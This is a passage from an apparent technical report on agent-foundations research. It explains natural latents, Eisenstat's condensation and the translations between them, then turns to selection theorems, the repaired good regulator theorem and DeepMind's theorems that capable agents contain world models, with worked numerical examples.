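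Hallgren is wrong that finding a blanket and finding a minimum cut are the same problem. Two fair coins and their XOR share no information in pairs, so Hallgren's graph would show three unconnected variables, even though any two of them determine the third. Beck and Ramstead note that finding blankets is NP-hard even when the blankets never move, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of variables grows. Hallgren's search is fast because it solves an easier problem. It also uses fixed variables, so it can't follow a moving pattern such as a glider.

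In May 2026, the LessWrong post *Looking for papers on general formalizations of agency* asked for a definition that could, in principle, automatically detect agents in any dynamical system. Its author complained that many existing definitions quickly rely on terms such as "goal", "belief" and "sensor".

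## Natural latents and condensation

Natural latents and condensation are the first pair of theories in this report to have both separate inventors and proved translations in each direction. Wentworth and Lorell developed natural latents, and Eisenstat developed condensation in a 2025 paper. Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang, a master's student in applied mathematics who posts as Daniel C, published the translations in March 2026. Shallow Review's classification would make this a link within the natural abstractions program, but each theory has its own definitions and proofs.

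Two people can forecast the same data equally well but explain it with different hidden quantities. Both theories address when one person's hidden quantities can be worked out from the other's.

### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the observables, the pieces of data that both people are trying to explain. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the observables are independent of one another given Λ:

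P(x₁, …, xₙ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · … · P(xₙ | λ)

The other is redundancy, which means each observable alone determines Λ, so H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i.

For example, suppose a dealer has either a poker deck or a pinochle deck and shuffles it thoroughly. The observables are the order of the cards before the shuffle and the order after it. Either order reveals the type of deck, and for someone who already knows the type, the old order gives no information about the new one. The type of deck is therefore a natural latent. *Natural Latents* describes the general case, a process that conserves one part of a system's state while scrambling the rest.

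Either condition is easy to meet alone. A constant is redundant, since it can be worked out without any data. X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Meeting both conditions exactly is much harder. Wentworth and Lorell show that some quantity, such as the type of deck, must be fully determined by each observable, and that the observables must be independent given its value.

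Most data fit this pattern only roughly, so the theory measures the error in bits. The redundancy error is the largest of the entropies H(Λ | Xᵢ). With two observables, the mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information they still share once Λ is known.

### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem concerns two latents over the same observables. If M mediates and R is redundant, then M determines R.

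The proof is short for two observables and no errors. R can be calculated from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Once M is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the R calculated from X₁ is independent of the R calculated from X₂. These are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies, so R has just one possible value for each value of M.

The version with errors rests on two inequalities. The uncertainty about R given M splits into two parts:

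H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁)

The last term is at most H(R | X₁), since knowing M as well can only help. The information that R and X₁ share given M is at most I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₂), because whatever R reveals about X₁ is either already available from X₂ or comes from the part of R that X₂ leaves open. Adding these gives

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams and state the bound as the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

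A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent, so every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant latent. This makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other.

The translatability theorem applies this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, Bob's mediator determines it by the central theorem. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his mediator, so the guarantee requires Alice's latent to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

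The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. Even with the guarantee, agents who want to communicate have to find out which words refer to which natural latents, as Wentworth and Lorell note.

An earlier forum version of *Natural Latents* required only that X₁ and X₂ give the same information about the latent, not that either one determine it. Under that weaker condition, Alice could use the type of deck together with an unrelated coin toss. Both orders of the cards reveal the same part of this pair, the type of deck, but Bob cannot work out the coin toss. In the forum post announcing the 2025 version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call an earlier conference paper based on the weaker condition "mediocre". They also report a proof that a latent of the stricter kind exists whenever one of the weaker kind does. A result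 supporting that proof later turned out to be wrong, and they began trying to repair it with a different measure of error. The theorems above don't depend on the proof because they assume the stricter condition.

### Two batches of 1,000 flips

The paper's numerical example shows how tight the bound is. Carol has a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

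The coin's bias mediates exactly, because the batches are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it completely and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so for roughly 6 percent of possible coins, the second batch gives little idea of which side came up more often in the first, and about 1 bit of uncertainty remains.

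The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise. The terms in the inequality above are 0, 0 and 0.058, which gives a bound of 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty is lower, about 0.041 bits, because the exact bias predicts the first batch better than another batch of flips does.

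Neither quantity in this example is a natural latent. Two batches with the same median still share a lot of information about the bias, so the median doesn't mediate. The exact bias isn't redundant, because no finite batch determines all of its infinitely many digits. A rounded bias comes closer to meeting both conditions.

The proven error bound grows with the number of observables, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observables of 500 rolls each instead of 1,000 separate ones.

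### Filing information by the questions it helps answer

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables. Condensation deals with many latents, some shared by all the observables and others by only a few.

In *Condensation* (2025), a review of Eisenstat's paper, Demski explains the theory by imagining an information desk. Clerks keep their reference material in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, the equations should have their own notebook, tagged with both subjects, so that the clerk doesn't fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both. If visitors asked only one question at a time, duplication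 would not increase the amount of text fetched, and there would be no reason to have shared notebooks.

Condensation favours material that a reader can use in parts, whereas ordinary compression makes the whole collection as short as possible, often leaving it unreadable until someone unpacks all of it.

In the formal theory, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latents. There is one latent, Y[A], for each nonempty set A of observables, though most of them may be constant and so contain nothing. Y[A] contributes to the observables in A, and each observable must be a function of the latents that contribute to it. For a set of questions B, the conditioned score is

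Score(B) = Σ H(Y[A] | Y[⊋A])

The sum runs over every A that shares at least one observable with B, and Y[⊋A] means all the latents filed under larger sets that contain A. Conditioning on them is fair because a clerk who fetches the fluid mechanics notebook always has the differential equations notebook too. The score is at least H(X[B]), the entropy of the observables in B, because the fetched latents must contain enough information to reconstruct those observables. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this minimum for every B.

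Jan Kirchner's April 2026 exposition gives an example that can be checked by hand. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal probability. The three words together contain 4 bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word.

| Where the topic is filed | Cost of a question about words 1 and 2 | Entropy of words 1 and 2 |
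|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, each word stored whole | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Under words 2 and 3 only | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Under all three words | 3 bits | 3 bits |

In the middle row, word 1 still has to be stored whole, so the clerk reads the topic twice. The last row is a perfect condensation. The topic is also a natural latent over the three words, since each word reveals it and the words are independent once it is known.

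### When condensations are perfect and when they agree

Theorem 5.10 of Eisenstat's paper gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a condensation to be perfect. Each latent must be a function of any single observable it contributes to:

H(Y[A] | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i in A

The latents must also fit a Bayes net with arrows from larger sets to the smaller sets inside them, so that P(y) = Π P(y[A] | y[⊋A]).

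A later result makes it easy to see why. A participant in the Iliad fellowship, whom Chiang mentored, split the excess of the score over its minimum into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

Score(B) − H(X[B]) = D + H(latents fetched | X[B])

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the fetched latents and the distribution the Bayes net would give. It measures any dependence among latents that the larger-set latents don't explain. The other term is the uncertainty that remains about the latents once the answers are known, which represents material the clerk fetched but didn't need. A perfect score requires both terms to be zero for every set of questions.

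Some data, such as two fair coin flips and their XOR, have no perfect condensation. Any two of these three bits are independent, so a latent that can be computed from either one alone must be constant. Every shared latent is therefore empty. If the three bits are stored separately, a question about all of them takes 3 bits to answer, although their joint entropy is only 2 bits.

Theorem 5.15 concerns agreement. If Y and Z are two perfect condensations of the same observables, then for every set A,

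H(Y[⊇A] | Z[⊇A]) = H(Z[⊇A] | Y[⊇A]) = 0

Here Y[⊇A] means Y[A] plus every latent filed under a larger set containing A. The two modellers agree about these bundles, though not necessarily about each latent. In the word example, one modeller might file under word 1 only whether it is the first or second word of its topic, while the other files the whole word "cat". Both condensations are perfect, because the score counts only information that the larger-set latents don't already provide. The first modeller's entry reveals the second's only when combined with the topic.

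Theorem 6.8, which Eisenstat calls the objectivity theorem, extends this to imperfect condensations. Choose two groups of observables, B and C. Let U be all of the second modeller's latents that contribute to something in B, V all those that contribute to something in C, and W those on both lists. For two groups, the bound has the form

H(Y[A] | W) ≤ H(Y[A] | X[B]) + H(Y[A] | X[C]) + I(U; V | W)

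The first two terms on the right are small if either group of observables is enough to recover the first modeller's latent. The last is small if the second modeller's latents fit the Bayes net. Each additional group shortens the list W and adds one more term of each kind. There is a choice to make here, because larger groups make the latent easier to recover but also put more latents on both lists. (Kirchner gives the two agreement theorems as 4.15 and 5.8.)

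This bound has the same form as the one for natural latents. The first modeller's latent takes the place of R, the redundant latent, and W takes the place of the mediator, M. For two groups, Eisenstat's bound follows from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, with X[B] and X[C] as the two observables. The information they share given W can't exceed I(U; V | W), because each is a function of the latents on its own list. Repeating this step extends the result to more groups.

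### From one theory to the other

Gillen and Chiang worked out three constructions during a research residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad, two organisations that support theoretical work on alignment. They call a condensation ε-approximate if its score exceeds the minimum by at most ε bits for every set of questions.

The first construction starts from such a condensation and any set S of the observables. It combines all the latents that contribute to at least two members of S into one variable, Λ. This variable is a weak natural latent over S, meaning that it can be worked out from the observables in S even when any one of them is left out, though perhaps not from a single observable.

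When any one observable is left out, each part of Λ still contributes to at least one of the others, so answering questions about those others uses all of Λ. The excess score for those questions limits how uncertain Λ can be once the answers are known, which proves weak redundancy with an error of at most ε. Λ also mediates to within ε, because every latent outside it contributes to at most one member of S.

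If S has only two members, "all except one" means the other one, so weak redundancy is the same as ordinary redundancy. A good condensation therefore gives an ordinary natural latent for every pair of observables, and the translatability theorem is about pairs.

For larger sets, Gillen and Chiang give a condition under which the latent is natural in the strong sense. The latents that contribute to every member of S form an approximate natural latent over S if they determine nearly everything in the weak natural latent, so that the members of S share hardly any information at a lower level.

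A change to the word example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose the first two words are either both singular or both plural, with equal probability, while the third is always singular. A perfect condensation files the topic under all three words and the grammatical number under the first two. The weak natural latent over the three words is the topic together with the number, since any two words reveal both. No strong natural latent exists. A redundant latent can't include the number, because the third word doesn't reveal it, but without the number the first two words remain dependent.

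The remaining construction goes the other way. Given a natural latent Λ with mediation and redundancy errors of at most ε, file Λ under all the observables, file each observable under itself, and leave every other latent empty. The score is then

Score(B) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ), summed over i in B

Because Λ mediates, the sum is at most H(X[B] | Λ) + ε. Adding H(Λ) gives an upper bound of H(Λ, X[B]) + ε, which equals H(X[B]) + H(Λ | X[B]) + ε. Because Λ is redundant, H(Λ | X[B]) is also at most ε, so the result is a condensation with an error of at most 2ε.

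A weak natural latent isn't enough for this construction. In the XOR example, the three bits taken together form an exact weak natural latent, since any two determine the third, but no perfect condensation exists.

Gillen and Chiang also show that the exact agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Theorem 5.15. Filing an exact natural latent under the full set of observables gives a perfect condensation. For two such condensations, Theorem 5.15 implies that the latents filed under the full set, together with any filed under larger sets, determine each other. No set is larger than the full one, so the two natural latents determine each other. Theorem 5.15 covers many more cases, but in those it guarantees agreement about bundles of latents instead of a single one.

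Gillen and Chiang's clustering example shows what the extra generality is for. The data are 36 points in a plane, in four clusters arranged in two groups. The position of each group affects half of the points, the position of each cluster affects a quarter of them, and the clusters' shared shape affects all of them. A good condensation has a latent for each of these features, associated with the points it affects. A model that generates all the points from one block of random numbers scores perfectly on the question of where all 36 are, but badly on questions about only a few of them.

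### One coin in both theories

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and someone flips it in two batches of equal size. The bias is one bit of information, and it mediates exactly between the batches, meaning that they are independent given the bias.

If each batch is a single flip, the bias is a poor natural latent. A head raises the probability that the bias is 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.8. The remaining uncertainty about the bias, about 0.72 bits, is the redundancy error. The theory of condensation gives the same figure. If the bias is stored under both batches, answering a question about one flip takes 1 bit for the bias and 0.72 bits for the flip given the bias. The total of 1.72 bits exceeds the flip's entropy of 1 bit by 0.72 bits.

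The alternative is to store each batch separately, with no shared latent. Answering a question about one batch then uses no more stored information than necessary. Answering a question about both batches uses more than necessary, and the excess equals the information they share. In the theory of natural latents, this excess is the mediation error of a constant latent.

| Flips per batch | Largest excess with the bias as a latent | Largest excess with no shared latent |
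|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 10 | 0.07 bits | 0.88 bits |
| 20 | 0.006 bits | 0.99 bits |

With one flip per batch, it is better under both theories to do without the bias, because two flips share too little information to justify a concept. With four or more flips per batch, it is better to include the bias. With long batches, the bias is an almost perfect natural latent and gives an almost perfect condensation.

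Now suppose there are 1,000 flips, each a separate observable. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski writes that the probabilistic version of the theory picks out the bias as the latent in such a case. The bias saves about 277 bits on the question about all 1,000 flips, but a question about a single flip still takes 0.72 bits too many, however many other flips there are. By the strict definition, this is not a good approximate condensation, even though the bias is plainly the right concept for the data and any 20 of the flips determine it to within 0.006 bits.

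### What each theory takes from the other

Eisenstat notes that his paper's motivation resembles that of natural latents. By the removal test, this is a comparison, because deleting it would not change the definition of the score or the agreement theorems, which Eisenstat proves from his own lemmas. As the two-group case shows, he could have used Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem for the key step, but the step is so short that using the theorem would have saved little work. Wentworth and Lorell take nothing from condensation.

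According to Demski's review, Eisenstat also has a philosophical reservation about Wentworth's theory. He considers it too objective, because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world, and he is more interested in what different agents have in common. Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this difference, since it too gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct.

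Before Gillen and Chiang, nobody had worked through the relationship between natural latents and condensation mathematically. Their work is a translation on the four-step scale, and it depends entirely on both theories. It has been easy to overlook, as the post had 83 points on LessWrong but no comments when Chiang's author page was last captured.

The translation is useful mainly because it shows that anyone who finds a good condensation has also found a natural latent for each pair of observables. It hasn't yet led to a new theorem about natural latents, because the agreement result it recovers was already known and has an easier direct proof.

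Both theories also assume that the two agents already agree on how to divide the data into observables, and the translation does not remove this assumption. Eisenstat calls these variables "given" instead of "observables" because, as Demski explains, dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them.

### Eisenstat's research directions and other later work

In 2026, Eisenstat published the first parts of a survey of open problems in condensation. One of its main ideas, almost perfect condensation, deals with cases like the 1,000 flips. It requires a latent to be recoverable from any sufficiently large number of the observables it contributes to, rather than from each one alone. The number of latents must also be limited, and the latents must approximately fit the Bayes net.

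Eisenstat expects the strength of the agreement to depend on how distinct the latents are. A condensation is well separated if any two of its latents contribute to sufficiently different sets of observables. If both condensations are well separated, their latents should match one to one. If only one is, each of its latents should correspond to a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent in one should still be a function of a few latents in the other. He says these claims can be proved as theorems but gives no proofs in the survey.

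Eisenstat's example uses a bag of dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of two dice rolled once each, and each die contributes to many observations. One sum is weak evidence about either die, but the biases of all the dice can be inferred from many sums together. Eisenstat calls examples like this rather artificial and asks for better ones.

The definition is harder to apply to visual scenes. Suppose one latent gives the position of a tree, another gives the shape of one of its branches, and the observables are the colours of points in the picture. To know the tree's overall shape, one needs colours from all over it, including the branch. But if the tree's latent can't be recovered without points on the branch, the two latents are hard to separate. The definition works well only if the tree is much larger than the branch. Eisenstat also points out that a hundred neighbouring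 points are less informative than a hundred scattered ones, so he proposes replacing the simple count with a condition on how well the points cover the region.

A random walk shows why we should sometimes not expect two modellers' latents to match one-to-one. One modeller might summarise a long walk by its position at the halfway point, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another might divide the walk at slightly different times. Their latents don't correspond exactly, but a few of one modeller's positions are enough to estimate any position in the other's summary. Physicists face a similar problem when they describe a magnet near its critical temperature, where patterns of every size occur. Eisenstat would like to know what the objectivity theorem implies about two different ways of coarse-graining such a system.

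Eisenstat also asked how almost perfect condensation relates to the score. The Iliad fellow answered this by splitting the excess score into two parts. A low score implies the conditions on recovery and on the Bayes net, but not the limit on the number of latents. The converse needs a stronger recovery condition than Eisenstat's, because the score also counts questions about very few observables. This work depends completely on Eisenstat's theory, and he commented on a draft of it.

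Another open problem concerns the algorithmic version of condensation, which uses strings of bits instead of random variables. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70 percent of the bits are ones. Ideally, one latent would record this percentage and a separate string would record what is particular to each bit. Each bit contains about 0.88 bits of information on average, but a string can't be shorter than one bit, so knowing the percentage doesn't shorten the strings. The theory must either drop the percentage or group bits together, and with grouping, answering a question about a single bit requires reading the string for its whole group.

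Demski suggests letting symbols vary in length according to their probability. For example, if sunny, cloudy and rainy days are equally common, each would have a symbol about 1.58 bits long. Eisenstat has an unpublished approach in which the top latent generates a probability distribution over the other latents, and this distribution determines how they are scored.

Kirchner tried the score on language models. He extracted features from a model's internal activity by three methods: sparse autoencoders, which are trained to find features that are rarely active; principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation; and random directions, as a control. He then assigned each feature to the word positions it correlated with and compared the scores.

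On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86 percent of the best possible saving. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature detected "once upon a time there was a". Principal component analysis did best on a task in which the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first. Each of the sparse autoencoder's four yes-or-no features detected one particular word. A feature that is on 2 percent of the time carries at most 0.14 bits, while one on 20 percent of the time, like those from principal component analysis, can carry up to 0.72 bits.

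On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing the words separately. Kirchner attributes this to the choice of observables, since the fifth word of one passage has no particular relation to the fifth word of another. He suggests using grammatical units instead of positions. The experiments use Eisenstat's definition of the score but don't test his main claim. Testing it would require training two models separately on the same data and checking whether their best-scoring features determine each other, which Kirchner leaves for later work.

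## Selection theorems and later theorems about world models

Natural latents and condensation describe agents that already have models of the world. The selection theorems program is about why a system would have such a model, or a goal, at all. Two of the main theorems on this subject since 2021 come from researchers at Google DeepMind, who cite Wentworth only about a flaw in an older result. A 2026 paper that adopts the program's name uses a lemma from the DeepMind researchers but none from Wentworth.

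### What the proposal asks for

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth asks what an agent's parts are, what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical system that implements the agent. A selection theorem usually assumes some of the answers and derives the rest. It can prove that one kind of strategy does better than every other without mentioning evolution or training, because selection should then favour that kind.

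Most of the theorems he gathers are decades older than the program. Dutch book arguments go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. They show that a bettor whose prices break the laws of probability will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, spends $1.20 to get back $1. The classic coherence theorems, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and by Leonard Savage, date from the 1940s and 1950s.

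The Kelly criterion, from 1956, gives the fraction of their money that gamblers should bet to make it grow fastest in the long run. On an even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, the fraction is 20 percent. If gamblers who bet different fixed fractions play for long enough, the one who follows Kelly's rule almost certainly ends up with nearly all the money. An observer can work out from the size of that gambler's bet what chance of winning the gambler assumes, so selection for wealth favours gamblers whose behaviour encodes a correct probability.

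Wentworth's own contributions include the result about logical inductors and an argument about agents whose preferences depend on their internal state. Such an agent may act for several utility functions at once, choosing options that can't be improved according to one function without getting worse according to another. He also lists his repair of the good regulator theorem, which is most closely connected to later work.

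In the comments on *Selection Theorems*, Linda Linsefors described a theorem about learning algorithms that she and three co-authors had proved. It covers situations where the outcome depends on both the action the learner takes and the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Wentworth replied that this was "definitely a selection theorem". A theorem can therefore fall within the program's subject without drawing on its work.

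A reviewer who posts as DragonGod found the program exciting but too narrow. The coherence theorems assume that preferences are complete, never change and don't depend on how the agent reached its present situation. These assumptions don't describe people or markets well. DragonGod also doubted that "agent" was the right category, since a language model trained only to predict text doesn't fit it. The later theorems assume only that a system performs well, so they avoid the assumptions about preferences.

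### The repaired good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator, a device that observes the state of a system and acts to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way, and they called such a regulator a model of the system. By that definition, a device that does the same thing in every state is also a model. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a forum post from November 2024, notes that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still disagree about whether it shows what its title claims.

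Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, published earlier in 2021 than the proposal, changes the problem so that the regulator has to remember something. The regulator receives information X about a system's state S and stores a summary M. Later it receives further information Y, which determines what game it is playing, and it chooses an action using only M and Y.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The regulator maximises expected utility, M contains no more information than this requires, and the games are varied enough that if two values of X imply different probabilities for S, at least one value of Y calls for different actions. To simplify the proof, Wentworth also assumes that there is only one optimal strategy. He concludes that M corresponds one-to-one with the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities that a Bayesian would assign to the states after seeing X.

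For example, suppose a traveller checks a barometer before leaving home. Its four possible readings imply a 20, 60, 60 and 90 percent chance of rain. Getting wet would cost the traveller $10, and a shop on the way sells umbrellas. If an umbrella always costs $5, it is worth buying whenever the chance of rain exceeds 50 percent, so the traveller only needs to remember whether it does. If the price could be either $5 or $7.50, the traveller also needs to remember whether the chance exceeds 75 percent. The smallest sufficient memory then has three states, one for each probability, and doesn't record which of the two 60 percent readings occurred.

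The proof follows the same reasoning. If two readings give the same posterior, they pose the same decision problem and lead to the same strategy, so a minimal memory stores them identically. If their posteriors differ, at least one game requires different actions, so an optimal regulator must store them differently. The regulator needs a model because the later games vary. With a single price, the traveller could do without the probabilities.

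The theorem requires exactly optimal decisions and an exactly minimal memory, with no error bound for regulators that fall slightly short of these conditions. It also does not specify how the regulator encodes the posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* starts from a simpler version in Wentworth's post, without the later games, and allows the outcome to depend partly on chance.

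### Agents that adapt to changes in the world

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes one decision in a world of causally linked variables. The decision affects the agent's utility but not the other variables the utility depends on, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis. An outsider may intervene on any variable, for instance by fixing or flipping its value, or may choose at random among such interventions. The agent knows what the outsider has done but can't retrain.

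They assume that after every such change, the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible. The agent's decisions alone are then enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the utility. The reconstruction is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, the error in each of the model's probabilities is at most proportional to δ, though the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. The result holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the probabilities of the variables.

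The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent earns 1 for correctly guessing a hidden bit that is 1 with probability 0.2. An observer who doesn't know this probability sets the bit to 1 with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The agent's best guess changes from 0 to 1 when the probability that the bit is 1, q + 0.2(1 − q), reaches one half, at q = 0.375. The observer can solve for 0.2 after seeing the guess change at that value of q.

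If the agent's expected reward may fall short by 0.02, it might change its guess slightly too early or too late, and the observer's estimate could be wrong by about 0.016. Allowing twice the shortfall roughly doubles the error. To find causal links, the observer sets another variable to a particular value and checks whether the switching point moves.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. They expected the theorem to extend to decisions that do affect the world. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper whose title reports this extension.

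### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the world fixed and vary the goal. The world has finitely many states, and the agent sees which state it is in. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Goals may have up to n successive steps. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

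|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

| Transition probability P | Steps n | Failure rate δ | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best agent must still have an accurate world model if it can pursue long enough goals. But in the last row, the bound on the model's error is larger than the probability itself, so even a perfect agent's model might contain almost no information about rare events.

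This proof also uses switching points. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens on 70 percent of pushes. Its goal is to push the door 100 times and have it open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. The best robot chooses "more than k" when k is 69 or less and "at most k" when k is 70 or more. An observer who varies k sees the choice switch at 70 and learns that the door opens with a probability of about 0.7.

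Richens and colleagues prove that no such procedure works for an agent whose goals concern only the next state, because its best policy can be the same whatever the transition probabilities are. They also tested a version of the method on an agent in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

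The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Wentworth's theorem is about memory inside the regulator, so it comes closer to describing internal structure, but it requires stricter assumptions.

### Why the resemblance is not dependence

Richens and Everitt cite Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* once, for the point that Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem could be trivially true. They accessed it in October 2023, four months before their own paper came out, and they cite nothing from the other four programs. Richens and colleagues mention Wentworth in connection with the same flaw in the theorem. They also cite work by Dalrymple and others for the idea of checking an AI's plans against a world model, but not for anything about boundaries.

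The mentions of Wentworth are courtesy references on the four-step scale. Deleting them would remove only part of a sentence from each paper's discussion of earlier work. Richens and Everitt take their framework from research on causal influence diagrams, which add decisions and utilities to a causal graph. The 2025 paper uses standard models of sequential decisions.

A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that all these researchers knew Conant and Ashby's theorem and thought it proved too little. The wider debate was also familiar in AI, where the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model. A proof that behaviour requires a model has to rule out success that comes from luck or a very simple strategy, and a natural way to do this is to require good performance in many different situations. Wentworth varies the games, Richens and Everitt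 vary the world, and Richens and colleagues vary the goals.

Wentworth's post may have given the DeepMind researchers a clearer idea of what a better theorem should prove, but nothing in their papers shows this. The two later theorems don't depend on his proof, so a mistake in it wouldn't affect them, and extending his theorem to imperfect regulators wouldn't improve their error bounds.

### Work that takes up the proposal

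Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, credits Wentworth with the style of argument and calls the paper's results selection theorems. The theorem for fully observed worlds relaxes the 2025 result in two ways. The agent may choose at random, and it needs to perform well only on average over the goals, with an average regret of δ̄. The average error in the estimated transition probabilities is then at most

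t/√n + δ̄/c + O(1/n)

Here t and c depend on a setting that the analyst chooses, with typical values of 1.73 and 0.67. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 1 percent, the first two terms total about 0.03. Unlike the bound of Richens and colleagues, this one doesn't shrink to zero as goals get longer, because the regret term stays the same. An agent with low average regret can still fail completely at a small share of the goals.

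Nayebi's proof uses Lemma 6 of the 2025 paper to get the best achievable chance of having at most k successes in n attempts, and the best achievable chance of having more than k. The proof would have a gap without the lemma, whereas Wentworth's work gives Nayebi's paper only its label and part of its motivation. The dependence on the lemma would be fairly easy to remove, because the chances are those of n tosses of a biased coin. The agent can always return to the right state and try again, and it can't influence whether an attempt succeeds.

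Wentworth's mathematics would have been more relevant to Nayebi's results about agents that see only part of the world. One result concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. Suppose two such histories are equally common, and an event has an 80 percent chance after one and a 20 percent chance after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them wins only half its bets, while the best agent wins 80 percent. An agent with low regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

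This is very close to the step in the repaired good regulator theorem where different posteriors require different memories, but it adds a numerical penalty for merging them. Nayebi cites Conant and Ashby, and also Wentworth's proposal, but not the post with the repair. Nayebi also finds that yes-or-no bets can't reveal whether an event has a 60 or a 90 percent chance, since the best bet is the same in both cases. Bets against lotteries with different odds can, just as a variety of umbrella prices can. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05.

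Santiago Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the work of Richens and colleagues in a similar direction. According to Nayebi, however, Cifuentes still assumes that the goals are fully observed.

One question in Wentworth's proposal is whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal architecture. A table listing the right action for every possible history would behave like an agent without containing a recognisable goal or model. Alex Altair of Dovetail Research addressed this question in a 2024 post, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) cites that post for its framing but takes its setting from Richens and colleagues.

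Harwood and his co-authors consider the goals in the 2025 paper unnatural, so they study an agent that maximises a single reward. The world has n states, and the agent has m possible actions in each. An observer initially considers all transition probabilities equally likely. If the reward isn't the same in every state, learning the optimal policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world.

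The proof is mostly counting. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ ways to assign an action to each state. Relabelling the actions turns any of these policies into any other, so each is optimal in an equal share of the possible worlds. Ties between policies have total probability zero. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible worlds to 1/mⁿ of them, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

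In a world with 20 states and five actions, the best policy for a given reward provides about 46 bits of information about the world, although describing such a world takes 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent with one goal may therefore need to know very little about its surroundings. The worst policy for that reward provides just as much information, because it is the best policy for the opposite reward, so the figure doesn't measure competence.

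The theorem uses no lemma from Richens and colleagues. It shares their definition of an environment, but that definition is standard in reinforcement learning, so the dependence is slight. Harwood and colleagues say their result doesn't concern the form of an internal model, so it leaves the architecture question unanswered. An optimal lookup table, for example, would contain the same number of bits.

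### Wentworth's two programs

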